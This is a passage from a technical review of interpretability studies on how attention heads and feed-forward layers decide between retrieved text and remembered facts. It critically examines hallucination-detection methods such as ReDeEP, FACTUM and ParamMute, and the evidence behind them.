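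They also found that GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts when the false sentence was removed. The data was supposed to include only prompts that the model completes correctly without that sentence. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main results held in both original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but one claim failed in Pythia. They found little sign of the true word at the subject in any layer, and its logit was higher at the relation words, such as "was developed by".

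Dotsinski and colleagues then tried Llama 3.1 8B, where the heads were much less specialised. One head contributed heavily to the false word, while support for the true word was spread over several. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 were about vehicles or computers, and adjusting the same heads did not work for subjects that were rare in the data. Some names contain the true answer, as "Apple A5" does, so a head that copies from the name could produce "Apple" without any recall.

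### The same head in different prompts

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea that each head has a fixed role. It ranked heads by how strongly they favoured the context's answer when the text simply replaced the right answer with a wrong one. It then tested the top four on conflicts in which the misleading text was coherent, and two of them acted as memory heads. Four heads are a small sample, but even one clear reversal shows that a head's role in one type of text may not carry over to another.

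The formula for a head's output makes this less surprising. The matrices W_V and W_O are fixed, but A(j) and x(j) depend on the prompt and on the earlier layers' computations. A head that attends to the last mention of a country passes on whatever the vector there contains, whether that came from a neighbouring sentence or from the weights. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* calls this a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

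Jin and colleagues placed a true sentence about the capital before the false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true capital in 97.6% of cases. The model's final position now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country's name, though the answer was the same as the remembered one. A head that we call a memory head because it supports "Warsaw" could therefore be recalling the answer or copying it from the text.

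The label "in-context head" needs the same care, because a head may matter for any task that uses the prompt. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave recent Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a website's name and address, and asked for one of the two. They kept only heads whose removal hurt performance on this task more than on several control tasks, such as asking what kind of record it was. Between one and nine heads per model passed this check and a further one. The prompts didn't conflict with the models' memory, so the experiment can't show that the same heads favour the context when the two conflict.

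As described in the previous section, Minder and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that switches their models between answering from the text and answering from memory. This is compatible with looking for heads, because several heads could write along that direction, and later heads could respond to it when they attend to the text or to the subject. A head that only sets the value along the direction wouldn't add anything to "Warsaw" or "London", so the direct score would miss it. We could look for such heads by removing candidates one at a time and measuring how much that value changes.

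This may also explain why lists of heads transfer poorly while the direction worked across several kinds of prompt. Different prompts could act on the same direction through different heads. But Minder and colleagues used other models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Images against memory

The most detailed recent study of individual heads, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures instead of false text. It tested five vision-language models on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. In separate prompts, the models had to name the colour of the strawberry in the picture and the usual colour of strawberries. They nearly always named the pictured colour correctly, but they named the usual colour correctly in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases, often giving the pictured colour instead.

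The researchers kept the examples where a model answered both questions correctly. They then patched each head's output at the final position from one prompt into the other. They classified a head as causal if its effects lay more than two standard deviations from the average along the main line of variation. This criterion selected 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network.

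By itself, that percentage is weak evidence that few heads matter, because as many could pass this threshold by chance. The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed the group of heads that carried the effect of the prompt, 68% to 96% of the remembered colours changed, compared with 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Removing the other classified heads, which worked against the patched answer, changed at most 19.2% of the remembered colours. The same procedure also found most of the same heads on a small second dataset with other kinds of conflict, such as a snowman in a desert.

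Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to use memory. Only a few late heads wrote the answer. Many of the others were just as necessary but added neither colour to the output, so the researchers call them routing heads. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the classified heads moved attention from the image to the text when the prompt asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, their attention to the image hardly changed, but the vectors they read did.

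The researchers acknowledge that some of these heads may respond to the wording of the question instead of the conflict, because the two prompts differ in words such as "here" and "usually". When they kept the prompt fixed and varied the image, removing the heads they identified changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The image still looks like the more robust source, but the contrast with memory is less extreme than the main result suggests.

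Feed-forward layers had weaker and less consistent effects. The table shows the percentage of remembered colours that changed when the researchers removed each group of components that carried the prompt's effect. A dash means no feed-forward layer qualified.

| Model | Attention heads | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | – |
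| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | – |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | – |

From this they infer that feed-forward layers amplify remembered knowledge after the heads have selected it. But they changed only the final position, while the storage account places recall at the subject's tokens, such as "strawberry". If feed-forward layers recall the colour there and heads then move it to the final position, we would expect the strong effects for heads and weak effects for feed-forward layers that the table shows at that position. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether feed-forward layers supply the remembered colour.

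### Do heads route facts or store them?

The other findings on heads are also mostly compatible with feed-forward layers being the source of remembered facts. If heads only extract what these layers have added at the subject, removing a memory head should still remove the remembered answer. Strengthening that head should help only if the fact is already present at the subject.

Some evidence points more directly to the feed-forward layers, but it is inconclusive. In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found that the first feed-forward layer raised the true word's logit at the subject of the second sentence from 0.9 to 1.93, before any later head could bring it to the end. But both values are small compared with a final logit of about 15, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

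Jin and colleagues set feed-forward outputs to zero, five layers at a time, and found that early layers mattered a great deal while late ones mattered little or not at all. But the early layers mattered for answers from context as well as answers from memory. They may be needed to process the prompt whichever answer follows, so this experiment doesn't show that they supply memory in particular.

Evidence also suggests that heads store some facts themselves. The memory head that Yu and colleagues studied has geographical content in its weights, which fits the work on deeper attention components that Hochman and colleagues review. But geographical output directions don't prove that a head links Poland to Warsaw, because a head that passes on any place name it receives would have them too.

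Paraselli and colleagues came closest to separating routing from storage when they stopped a named entity from attending to the false text, then restored the original feed-forward outputs at the entity's position. Restoring these outputs undid most of the shift towards memory. It should have made little difference if attention determined the answer without the feed-forward layers, so most of the text's influence on the entity must have passed through them.

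The heads in that experiment act at the entity's tokens, before information from those tokens reaches the final position. They may not be the memory and context heads of the earlier studies. Together, the results suggest that the false text acts through some heads to weaken recall at the entity's tokens, feed-forward layers then recall what they still can, and later heads move the competing answers to the final position. No single study has tested this whole sequence.

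The division between attention to the text and recall isn't strict. Blocking attention to the entity in the late layers as well slightly reduced the model's reliance on memory in many cases. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model may also recall facts about the entity where the false text mentions it, and that late attention can pick up these facts. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the country's name in a false sentence supports the remembered capital.

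The experiment does not show whether the feed-forward layers add "Warsaw" at the word "Poland" or only make "Poland" easier for later heads to use, with a head's own weights then supplying "Warsaw". Restoring the feed-forward outputs brings back the effect in either case.

To close this gap, we would have to look at the input to a memory head. The head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors x(j), and each of these is the sum of the word's initial vector and everything that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have added. If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, we can split the head's support for "Warsaw" exactly into contributions from each earlier component. If most of it comes from the initial vector of "Poland", the head's own matrices link the country to its capital. If most of it comes from feed-forward outputs at "Poland", those layers supply either the capital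 or a representation of the country that the head can use more easily.

Those last two possibilities need a further test. We could train a simple linear map to predict a country's capital from the vector at the country's name, using every country except Poland, and then apply it to Poland's vector before and after the feed-forward layers in question. The map can't have learned that Warsaw is Poland's capital. If it predicts "Warsaw" only after those layers, they have probably added the capital itself, and the memory head only has to carry it. To confirm this, we would replace the same feed-forward outputs with those for France and check whether the head's support moves from "Warsaw" to "Paris".

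## Copying heads and late feed-forward layers when documents are retrieved

The experiments on knowledge conflicts mostly used false texts, while retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems usually supply accurate ones. "Hallucination" here means a statement that the retrieved documents contradict or do not support, even if it is true. Sun and colleagues developed ReDeEP to find the components responsible for hallucinations. It scores how much attention heads use the documents and how much feed-forward layers use the model's memory, then predicts hallucination from both scores.

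Their main experiments used Llama2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, whose annotated responses include answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions written from structured data.

### The two ReDeEP scores

The External Context Score (ECS) applies to one head and one generated token. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among the tokens of the retrieved document, find the 10% to which the head attends most.
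2. Average the final-layer vectors of those tokens. Call the result e.
3. Compare e with x, the final-layer vector at the token the model is generating:

ECS = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

The head affects its own score mainly by selecting tokens in step 1. The calculation leaves out what the head adds to the residual stream, and the vectors come from the last layer, so they reflect every component's contribution. A head could therefore score well by attending to the right words even if other heads copied them into the answer.

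The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) applies to one feed-forward layer at one token. It uses the logit lens twice, just before the layer adds its output and just after. If p and q are the two resulting distributions over words, the score is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

PKS = ½ Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/m(w)] + ½ Σ q(w) ln[q(w)/m(w)]

where m(w) is the average of p(w) and q(w). The score is zero if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

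Suppose that only two words are possible, and a layer moves "Rome" from 0.7 to 0.4 and "Paris" from 0.3 to 0.6. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the two sums are

0.7 ln(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.047

0.4 ln(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) ≈ 0.045

and half of each gives a score of about 0.046 nats. If the document says "Rome" and the model remembers "Paris", this layer has moved the prediction towards memory. But a layer that moves it back, from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.3, gets exactly the same score, because swapping p and q doesn't alter the formula. The score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not whether the change came from memory. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

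### Copying heads and retrieval heads

A copying head raises the logit of whatever word it attends to. Researchers can look for such heads in the weights, without running the model. Multiplying a head's matrices by the model's input and output matrices gives one matrix that shows how attending to each word in the vocabulary would change the logit of every word. If most of this matrix's eigenvalues are positive, attending to a combination of words tends to raise the logits of that same combination.

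Computing these eigenvalues takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues estimate the balance of positive and negative ones from the matrix's trace and a rough bound on where the eigenvalues can lie. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it doesn't reliably show how many are positive. For example, eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 have a positive sum although three of the four are negative. The paper also describes ranking heads by the absolute value of the trace, which is a bigger problem because a head that strongly lowers the logits of the words it attends to could then rank as high as one that copies them. Ortu and colleagues found such suppressing heads in GPT-2 small.

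Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identify heads by what they do on real prompts. They hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. A head retrieves a token if the model is generating a word from the needle and the head attends most to that same word in the needle. Its score is

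retrieval score = needle tokens retrieved by the head / all needle tokens

A head that retrieves nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of the heads in each model qualified. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which is about optimising retrieval heads, restates this test.

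A head can meet one definition without meeting the other. A head that always attends to the previous token may have weights suited to copying but never retrieve anything from a document. The retrieval score doesn't measure what a head writes, so a head that attends to the right word and then suppresses it would also count as a retrieval head. Heads that meet both definitions are better candidates for copying a document's wording into an answer, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many of their copying heads are also retrieval heads.

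Disabling retrieval heads gives fairly direct evidence that they matter. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 retrieval heads in each model, scores on the needle test fell below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently. In one example, the needle was a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and the altered model's answer was the Golden Gate Bridge instead. With fewer heads disabled, models often retrieved only part of the needle. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads reduced Mistral-7B-Instruct's scores by up to 23.1%.

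Disabling these heads hardly affected answers that Mistral gave straight from memory. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because feed-forward layers store the knowledge, but their experiment didn't change those layers. It shows only that Mistral can recall answers without these heads. They also chose needles that the models could not know from training, so the test doesn't show what the heads do when the text conflicts with what a model has learned.

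### Differences between supported and unsupported responses

In Llama2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average ECS on supported responses than on hallucinated ones. The heads' scores are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 1,006 separate results would be. They all use the same final-layer vectors and differ only in which document tokens they include. If supported responses are closer in meaning to the document, almost any selection of its tokens will give them a higher score.

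The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads. A head's copying score correlated at 0.41 with the size of its difference and at 0.46 with how well its ECS tracked hallucination. Squaring these correlations shows that copying accounts for about a fifth of the variation between heads, so other properties must matter too.

A low ECS could mean that a head attended to the wrong passage, or that it attended to the right one and the model then failed to use it. To find out which was more common in hallucinated responses, Sun and colleagues identified the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether this passage exposed the error, and it did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information later, perhaps because other heads suppress it.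 The figure would be more informative alongside the rate for randomly chosen passages, since many passages in a short document may bear on the error.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, when the models hallucinated instead of finding the needle, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, which tends to attract attention whatever its content. The two results may differ just because of the length of the texts, since a needle among 50,000 tokens is easier to miss than a sentence in a short article.

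The parametric knowledge score (PKS) of later feed-forward layers was higher in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues call the layers most strongly correlated with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs" and conclude that these layers add too much parametric knowledge.

There are reasons to doubt that these layers are recalling facts. The storage account places recall in the middle layers at the last subject token, while the PKS covers the tokens of the response and differed most in late layers. Sun and colleagues also found that late layers had a lower PKS in supported responses to questions the model could answer correctly without the document than in hallucinated responses, which the paper describes as cases where the model did not know the answer. The researchers take this as support for their account, but it means that the supposed measure of recall was higher when the model had no correct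 fact to recall. This looks more like the late-layer activity that Saynova and colleagues found in guesses.

The PKS may also rise because the model is uncertain. If a layer adds 1 to the logit of one of two possible words, and both start with a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.029 nats. If that word already has a probability of 0.99, the same addition gives less than 0.001. The same contribution therefore gets a far higher score when the model is uncertain. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own words, was no better than guessing at detecting hallucinations from Llama2-7B on RAGTruth, which is evidence against uncertainty being the whole explanation. Uncertainty in the intermediate layers could still play a part, and comparing tokens with similar probabilities before the layer would show how much.

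The late-layer pattern has appeared in at least one other model. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed both scores for Qwen3-0.6b, a much smaller model, on questions about companies' financial reports. Late feed-forward layers again had a higher PKS in hallucinated responses, and heads had a lower ECS. But the researchers found no relation between a head's ECS and how much it copies, so they did not replicate the earlier finding about copying heads. They used a copying measure that needs less computation than Sun and colleagues' measure, which may explain some of the difference.

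### Interventions on supported responses

Sun and colleagues tested whether these components cause hallucination by changing how they work. They put random numbers in place of the attention scores in the 32 heads with the highest copying scores, so that those heads no longer attended to anything in particular. They also multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most related to hallucination. For comparison, they made the same changes to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers.

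They then measured the loss on supported responses, which is the average of −ln P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token. Both changes raised this loss much more than the same changes to the comparison components did.

This shows that disrupting the selected components makes good responses less likely, but not that the model would hallucinate instead. If the probability of a supported word falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the loss on that word rises from 0.51 to 1.61, whether the missing 0.4 goes to a false word, a harmless synonym or nonsense.

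The experiment also starts from good responses, although the claim is that feed-forward layers add too much when a model hallucinates in normal use. Increasing their contribution tenfold may go far beyond that excess. Some layers may also cause more damage simply because their normal output is larger, since the researchers matched layers by position, not output size. A better test would start from hallucinated responses, reduce the layers' contribution and check whether the document supports the new responses.

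### Detection with both scores

ReDeEP combines the scores for selected heads and layers into one number:

H = α · (sum of PKS) − β · (sum of ECS)

The weights α and β are positive, so a response is more suspect when feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the heads' chosen tokens don't resemble the output. One version works token by token. Another divides the document and the response into passages and compares them using vectors from a separate embedding model, so it depends partly on a model other than the one that wrote the response.

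The table gives the AUROC for Llama2-7B on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second collection of responses with accurate documents.

| Method | RAGTruth | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, by passage | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o-mini to check each claim against the document | 0.729 | 0.665 |
| ITI, a classifier trained on attention heads | 0.716 | 0.549 |
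| TruLens, which uses GPT-4o-mini to rate the overlap with the document | 0.651 | 0.711 |
| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.683 |

On RAGTruth, ReDeEP beats RAGAS by less than 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error. Its lead on Dolly is larger, but the researchers chose the heads, layers and weights for Dolly using data from Dolly itself. As mentioned earlier, another study found that settings tuned on RAGTruth performed at chance on Dolly. Perplexity and three other baselines have identical results for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B to the last decimal, which is probably an error, so the baseline figures also need some caution.

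The paper also tests each score alone, which gives a better idea of what the feed-forward layers contribute. These are the token-level results on RAGTruth.

| Model | PKS only | ECS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Adding the feed-forward score (PKS) to the attention score (ECS) improves detection by only 0.01 to 0.02. Much of ReDeEP's success on RAGTruth therefore seems to come from checking whether the response resembles the parts of the document that the heads attend to. This check is useful but provides little information about stored facts. On Dolly, however, the passage version for Llama3-8B did better with the PKS alone (0.733) than with the ECS alone (0.617).

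The selected layers aren't always late. For Llama3-8B on RAGTruth, the best token-level detector used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, so this result can't show that a few late layers are responsible.

Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the two scores from Qwen3-0.6b and compared it with other detectors by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of hallucinations detected. On Qwen's own responses, the classifier scored 74.7, RAGAS 77.7 and GPT-5 84.4. The classifier detected about 90% of the hallucinated responses, but more than a third of its warnings were false alarms.

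They also applied it to responses written by GPT-4.1 mini, with the scores taken from Qwen. The result was about the same (75.4) and close to GPT-5's 76.9. This is useful because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4.1 mini's internal values. But as with *Grounding Probes*, a second model's internal values can't have caused the errors, so the signal must reflect something in the text, such as a poor match with the document. The study included no interventions, so it supports a correlation but doesn't establish the cause.

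### Repairing responses as the model writes

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to change responses, with a method called Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF). AARF computes H for each token during generation. When H exceeds a threshold, it multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by a factor above one and those of the selected feed-forward layers by a factor below one. These factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly.

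This method tries to make the model's own responses better supported, which comes closer to the test that the earlier interventions left out. GPT-4o compared each repaired response with the original, and the researchers report that the method reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

However, the prompt for the GPT-4o judge labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline". A judge could favour the AARF answer just because "baseline" suggests the weaker method. Neutral labels in random order would have avoided this. The judge also assessed only truthfulness, so a response that copied whole sentences from the document could win even if it was a poor summary.

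The method changes both heads and feed-forward layers, so an improvement could come from either. Strengthening the heads might account for most of the improvement, since the PKS adds little to detection on RAGTruth. Running the method with each change alone would show how much each contributes.

### Stronger feed-forward output in correct citations

Results on citations seem to contradict the claim that more feed-forward activity means less grounding. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama 3 models write long reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each claim. A citation counts as hallucinated if the cited document doesn't support the sentence. In the paper's illustration, a report correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. A judge model labelled 31% of the smaller model's citations and 19% of the larger model's as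 hallucinated.

Dassen and colleagues measured internal values at the digit of the source number. One of their four scores, parametric force, is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Parametric force was higher for correct citations than for false ones in both models. They suggest that the feed-forward layers confirm what the model has read, and conclude that the layers' activity helps with citation.

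Their measure differs from the PKS, which could explain the disagreement. Suppose the model is already almost certain the next digit is "1". A layer that adds strongly to "1" contributes a long vector but barely changes the probabilities, so it has high parametric force and a low PKS. Both studies could therefore be right about their own measures. To compare them properly, we would need both scores for the same tokens.

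A citation digit is also an unusual place to look for memory, because the model can't have learned in training that a claim about a dose comes from source 1 of this prompt. The feed-forward layers may be recalling the dose itself from training, as Dassen and colleagues suggest, or they may be processing what attention heads have just brought in from the document. In either case, strong feed-forward output would not be a sign that memory is displacing the text.

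Dassen and colleagues reduced each score to a single feature per citation, such as its slope across the layers, and chose whichever feature best predicted the labels. "More parametric force" may therefore describe how the force changes from layer to layer rather than its overall amount.

To compare detection, they recomputed Sun and colleagues' two scores and trained the same kind of classifier on these and on their own four. With logistic regression, the new scores reached an AUROC of 0.737 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.536 for the old ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the values were 0.715 and 0.668. Another classifier raised the old scores' AUROC for the 8B model to 0.613, but perplexity alone reached 0.670, so the old scores evidently do not transfer well to citations.

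Dassen and colleagues blame the unreliability of the logit lens, and say that the ECS covers the whole prompt, not just the documents. The second criticism doesn't match the published formula, which selects tokens only from the retrieved text. It's also unclear whether their own scores describe a stable mechanism. In the smaller model, what the attention and feed-forward layers add was more closely aligned for correct citations. In the larger model, the alignment for correct citations was higher or lower depending on the classifier, because each classifier used its own set of features.

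### Suppressing selected layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested the feed-forward claim by turning layers off. They first measured each layer's activation ratio, the share of its neurons with an activation above zero. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, a narrow range of layers had a higher ratio for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones. They found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 19 to 27 in a 32-layer model.

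The answers labelled "unfaithful" came from the model's memory, not from reading a document and ignoring it. The researchers asked each question five times without a document and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. Two other language models then checked that answer against the accurate document, and it was labelled unfaithful if it conflicted. Both groups therefore consist of answers from memory and differ mainly in that one group is wrong. The activation gap may show whether the model recalled something false or true, rather than whether it used memory or a document.

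The interventions are more informative. Huang and colleagues multiplied the activations in the selected layers by a factor λ, which scales each layer's output by the same factor. The wrong remembered answers became steadily less likely as λ fell from 1 to 0, and more likely when it was raised to 1.25. The paper's appendix contradicts itself about the faithful answers, saying in one place that they became more likely as λ fell and in another that they became slightly less likely. It is therefore unclear whether suppressing these layers also makes faithful answers less likely.

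The full method sets λ to 0 in eight layers and then trains the model to prefer the document. The table separates these two steps, using questions where the model's memory conflicts with an accurate document. It shows the percentage of answers that match each source, averaged over six datasets. The first row is calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Version of Llama3-8B-Instruct | Matches the document | Matches memory |
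|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Suppression and training | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Suppression alone increased the answers that follow the document and reduced those that follow memory. This supports the claim that these layers promote wrong remembered answers when a document is available. It is stronger evidence than the rise in loss that Sun and colleagues report, because the answers themselves changed in the predicted direction.

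This result is weaker evidence that feed-forward layers are special. When the researchers instead suppressed the attention outputs of the same eight layers and then trained the model, 68.4% of answers matched the document and 6.8% matched memory. Suppressing the feed-forward layers did better by only 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Suppressing random feed-forward layers gave 67.7% and 7.2%, slightly worse on both measures than training with no suppression. The choice of layers evidently matters, but perhaps both the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers at this depth contribute to remembered answers.

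Training without suppression can achieve much of the same effect. On a test with deliberately false documents, the full method raised the share of answers that followed the text from 26.2% to 81.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.0%.

### The cost to ordinary recall

Turning off eight feed-forward layers removes a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers, so we would expect some loss of knowledge. Huang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct answers when it had no document. This probability fell after suppression and was extremely low after the training that followed.

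The training contributes to this by design. One of its two parts minimises

max(0, γ − log P(answer given question and document) + log P(answer given question alone))

The model can reduce this loss by making the correct answer more likely with the document or less likely without it. The margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training. At 5, the loss reaches zero only when the document makes the answer e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. The easiest way to reach that ratio may be to make the model less likely to give correct answers from memory.

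Even so, these results don't measure how much knowledge the model lost, because the researchers tested only questions that it already answered wrongly from memory. Their dataset also contains about 24,000 questions that the unchanged model answered correctly without a document. Asking those again after suppression, and before any training, would measure the loss directly.

Suppressing more feed-forward layers, up to 15, kept reducing answers from memory, but answers that matched the document dropped sharply once ten were suppressed. Suppressing the lowest layers also did considerable harm. Some feed-forward layers must therefore help the model use a document, which would be unexpected if attention heads alone handled the document and feed-forward layers only supplied facts from memory.

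AARF should reduce recall less, because it weakens the selected layers without turning them off, and only at tokens that look suspect. But Sun and colleagues tested it only with accurate, relevant documents, and Huang and colleagues made sure that their documents contained the answers. A real search system sometimes returns nothing useful, and the model may then be able to answer only from the knowledge that both methods suppress. ECS is likely to be low in that case, so AARF could weaken the recall that the model depends on.

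## Where false answers arise when there is no document

A model given only a question must answer from memory, guess or decline. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer. If feed-forward layers add a subject's attributes and attention heads then extract the relevant one, as described earlier, a false answer could arise at either step. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to sort errors by which step failed.

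The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 fill-in questions from ParaRel, a collection of facts. For each question, they took the capitalised word that the model rated most likely as its answer, and counted an error if the true answer didn't begin with that word. They did this even when the model rated an ordinary word such as "a" more likely. They dropped questions for which none of the 50 most likely words was capitalised, which left about 51,000 for Llama-2 and 32,000 for GPT-J. Some of the remaining errors may be guesses that the model would not have given by itself.

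### Enrichment errors and extraction errors

To sort the errors, the researchers applied the logit lens to what each feed-forward layer adds at the last subject token. They ranked all the words in the vocabulary by the resulting scores and noted the true answer's best rank in any layer:

best rank = min over layers l of rank(true answer, m(l))

If the true answer's best rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 words for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models), they concluded that the feed-forward layers had retrieved the answer but attention heads had failed to select it. They call this an extraction error. If the true answer never reached the top 1%, they call it an enrichment error, because the layers had added too little information about the subject.

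Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If "Canberra" ranks 150th at layer 12, the mistake is an extraction error, even if the word ranks far lower everywhere else. If it never ranks above 2,000th, the mistake is an enrichment error. (The ranks are invented.)

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, as a share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
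| Extraction errors, as a share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The paper suggests that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia, even though its share of enrichment errors was more than twice Pythia's. The difference may instead arise because the logit lens works less well on GPT-J's feed-forward layers. We could check this by comparing how often the true answer reaches the top 1% when each model answers correctly. The paper reports only that it does so for the vast majority of correct answers.

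The cut-off itself creates the two classes. Ranks form a continuous scale, and a limit of 0.5% or 2% would move some errors from one class to the other. The limit is also generous, because the answer has to pass it in only one layer. If ranks were random and independent from layer to layer, a word would pass somewhere in Llama-2's 32 layers with a probability of 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. (Ranks in neighbouring layers are probably related, so this is only a rough guide.)

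The right answer can rank well above chance even if the model hasn't retrieved the fact. There are about 200 countries, so a layer that promotes country names in general could put the right one among the top 320 words. The model might then represent only that the answer is a country, and the test would still attribute the error to its attention heads. Running the same test on invented subjects would show how often this happens.

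The researchers looked for differences that don't depend on the cut-off. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the model still preferred its wrong answer to the true one in 86% of cases for enrichment errors and 45% for extraction errors. This supports a real difference between the two kinds of error, though it could be one of degree, since an answer that already ranks high needs a smaller change to rank above another.

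They also claim that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but they report that the average entropy of the prediction, which rises with uncertainty, was lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

### Patching the wrong answers

Yu, Cao and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the suspected components cause the errors. They measured how strongly a model prefers its wrong answer with

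y = log [P(wrong answer) / P(true answer)]

which is above zero whenever the wrong answer is more likely. The paper describes three runs:

1. Run the original question, save the internal values and compute y.
2. Add noise to the subject's name and compute the same quantity, y′. Keep only the noise that makes the model "truthful", which the paper defines as y′ < 1.
3. Run the noised question again, but replace one internal value with the value from the original question. Compute the result, y″.

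The second run's threshold, y′ < 1, is too loose for its purpose. The true answer is more likely than the wrong one only if y′ is below 0. With natural logarithms, y′ < 1 also includes cases in which the wrong answer is up to 2.7 times as likely as the true one. The researchers may have meant that the ratio inside the logarithm should be below 1, which would be correct.

The paper describes the third run inconsistently, which is a more serious problem. It first describes the run as inserting a value from the original, mistaken run into the noised one. But it then explains the effect as the result of the opposite patch, which overwrites a value in the mistaken run with one from the truthful run, and defines the effect as y″ − y.

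These two procedures would rank components in opposite orders. Suppose y is 2, y′ is −1, and one component accounts for the whole error. The first procedure inserts that component's original value into the noised run, which would bring the error back, so y″ would be 2 and the effect 0. The second inserts its noised value into the original run, which would remove the error, so y″ would be −1 and the effect −3. A component that doesn't contribute to the error would score −3 under the first procedure and 0 under the second.

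The paper reports that feed-forward outputs in lower layers contribute most to enrichment errors, and attention outputs in upper layers contribute most to extraction errors. It shows these effects as heatmaps without numerical values, so readers can't use the numbers to tell which procedure produced them. The researchers patched feed-forward outputs only at the last subject token and attention outputs only at the final position, so they could not have detected the role of the late feed-forward layers at the final position that Saynova and colleagues linked to guessing.

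Whichever procedure the experiment used, adding noise can't supply a missing fact. If adding noise to a name makes the true answer more likely than the wrong one, the noise probably weakened an association with the wrong answer. The experiment may therefore locate what promotes "Sydney", but it doesn't show that the error arose because the layers failed to add "Canberra".

Varying the wording of a question would provide a cleaner test. Suppose two questions begin with the same name and ask for the same fact in different words, but the model answers only one correctly. Words after the name can't affect its vectors, so the feed-forward layers added the same information there both times, and the failure must have come later. An error that persists across many wordings is more likely to come from a missing fact. Kim and colleagues divide confident errors in a similar way, and this test needs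 no cut-off in the logit lens.

### Retraining on the questions a model got wrong

The researchers also tried to repair both steps by fine-tuning. Besides ordinary training on the right answers, their method minimises

− Σ log p_m(true answer) − Σ log [p_a(true answer) / p_a(wrong answer)]

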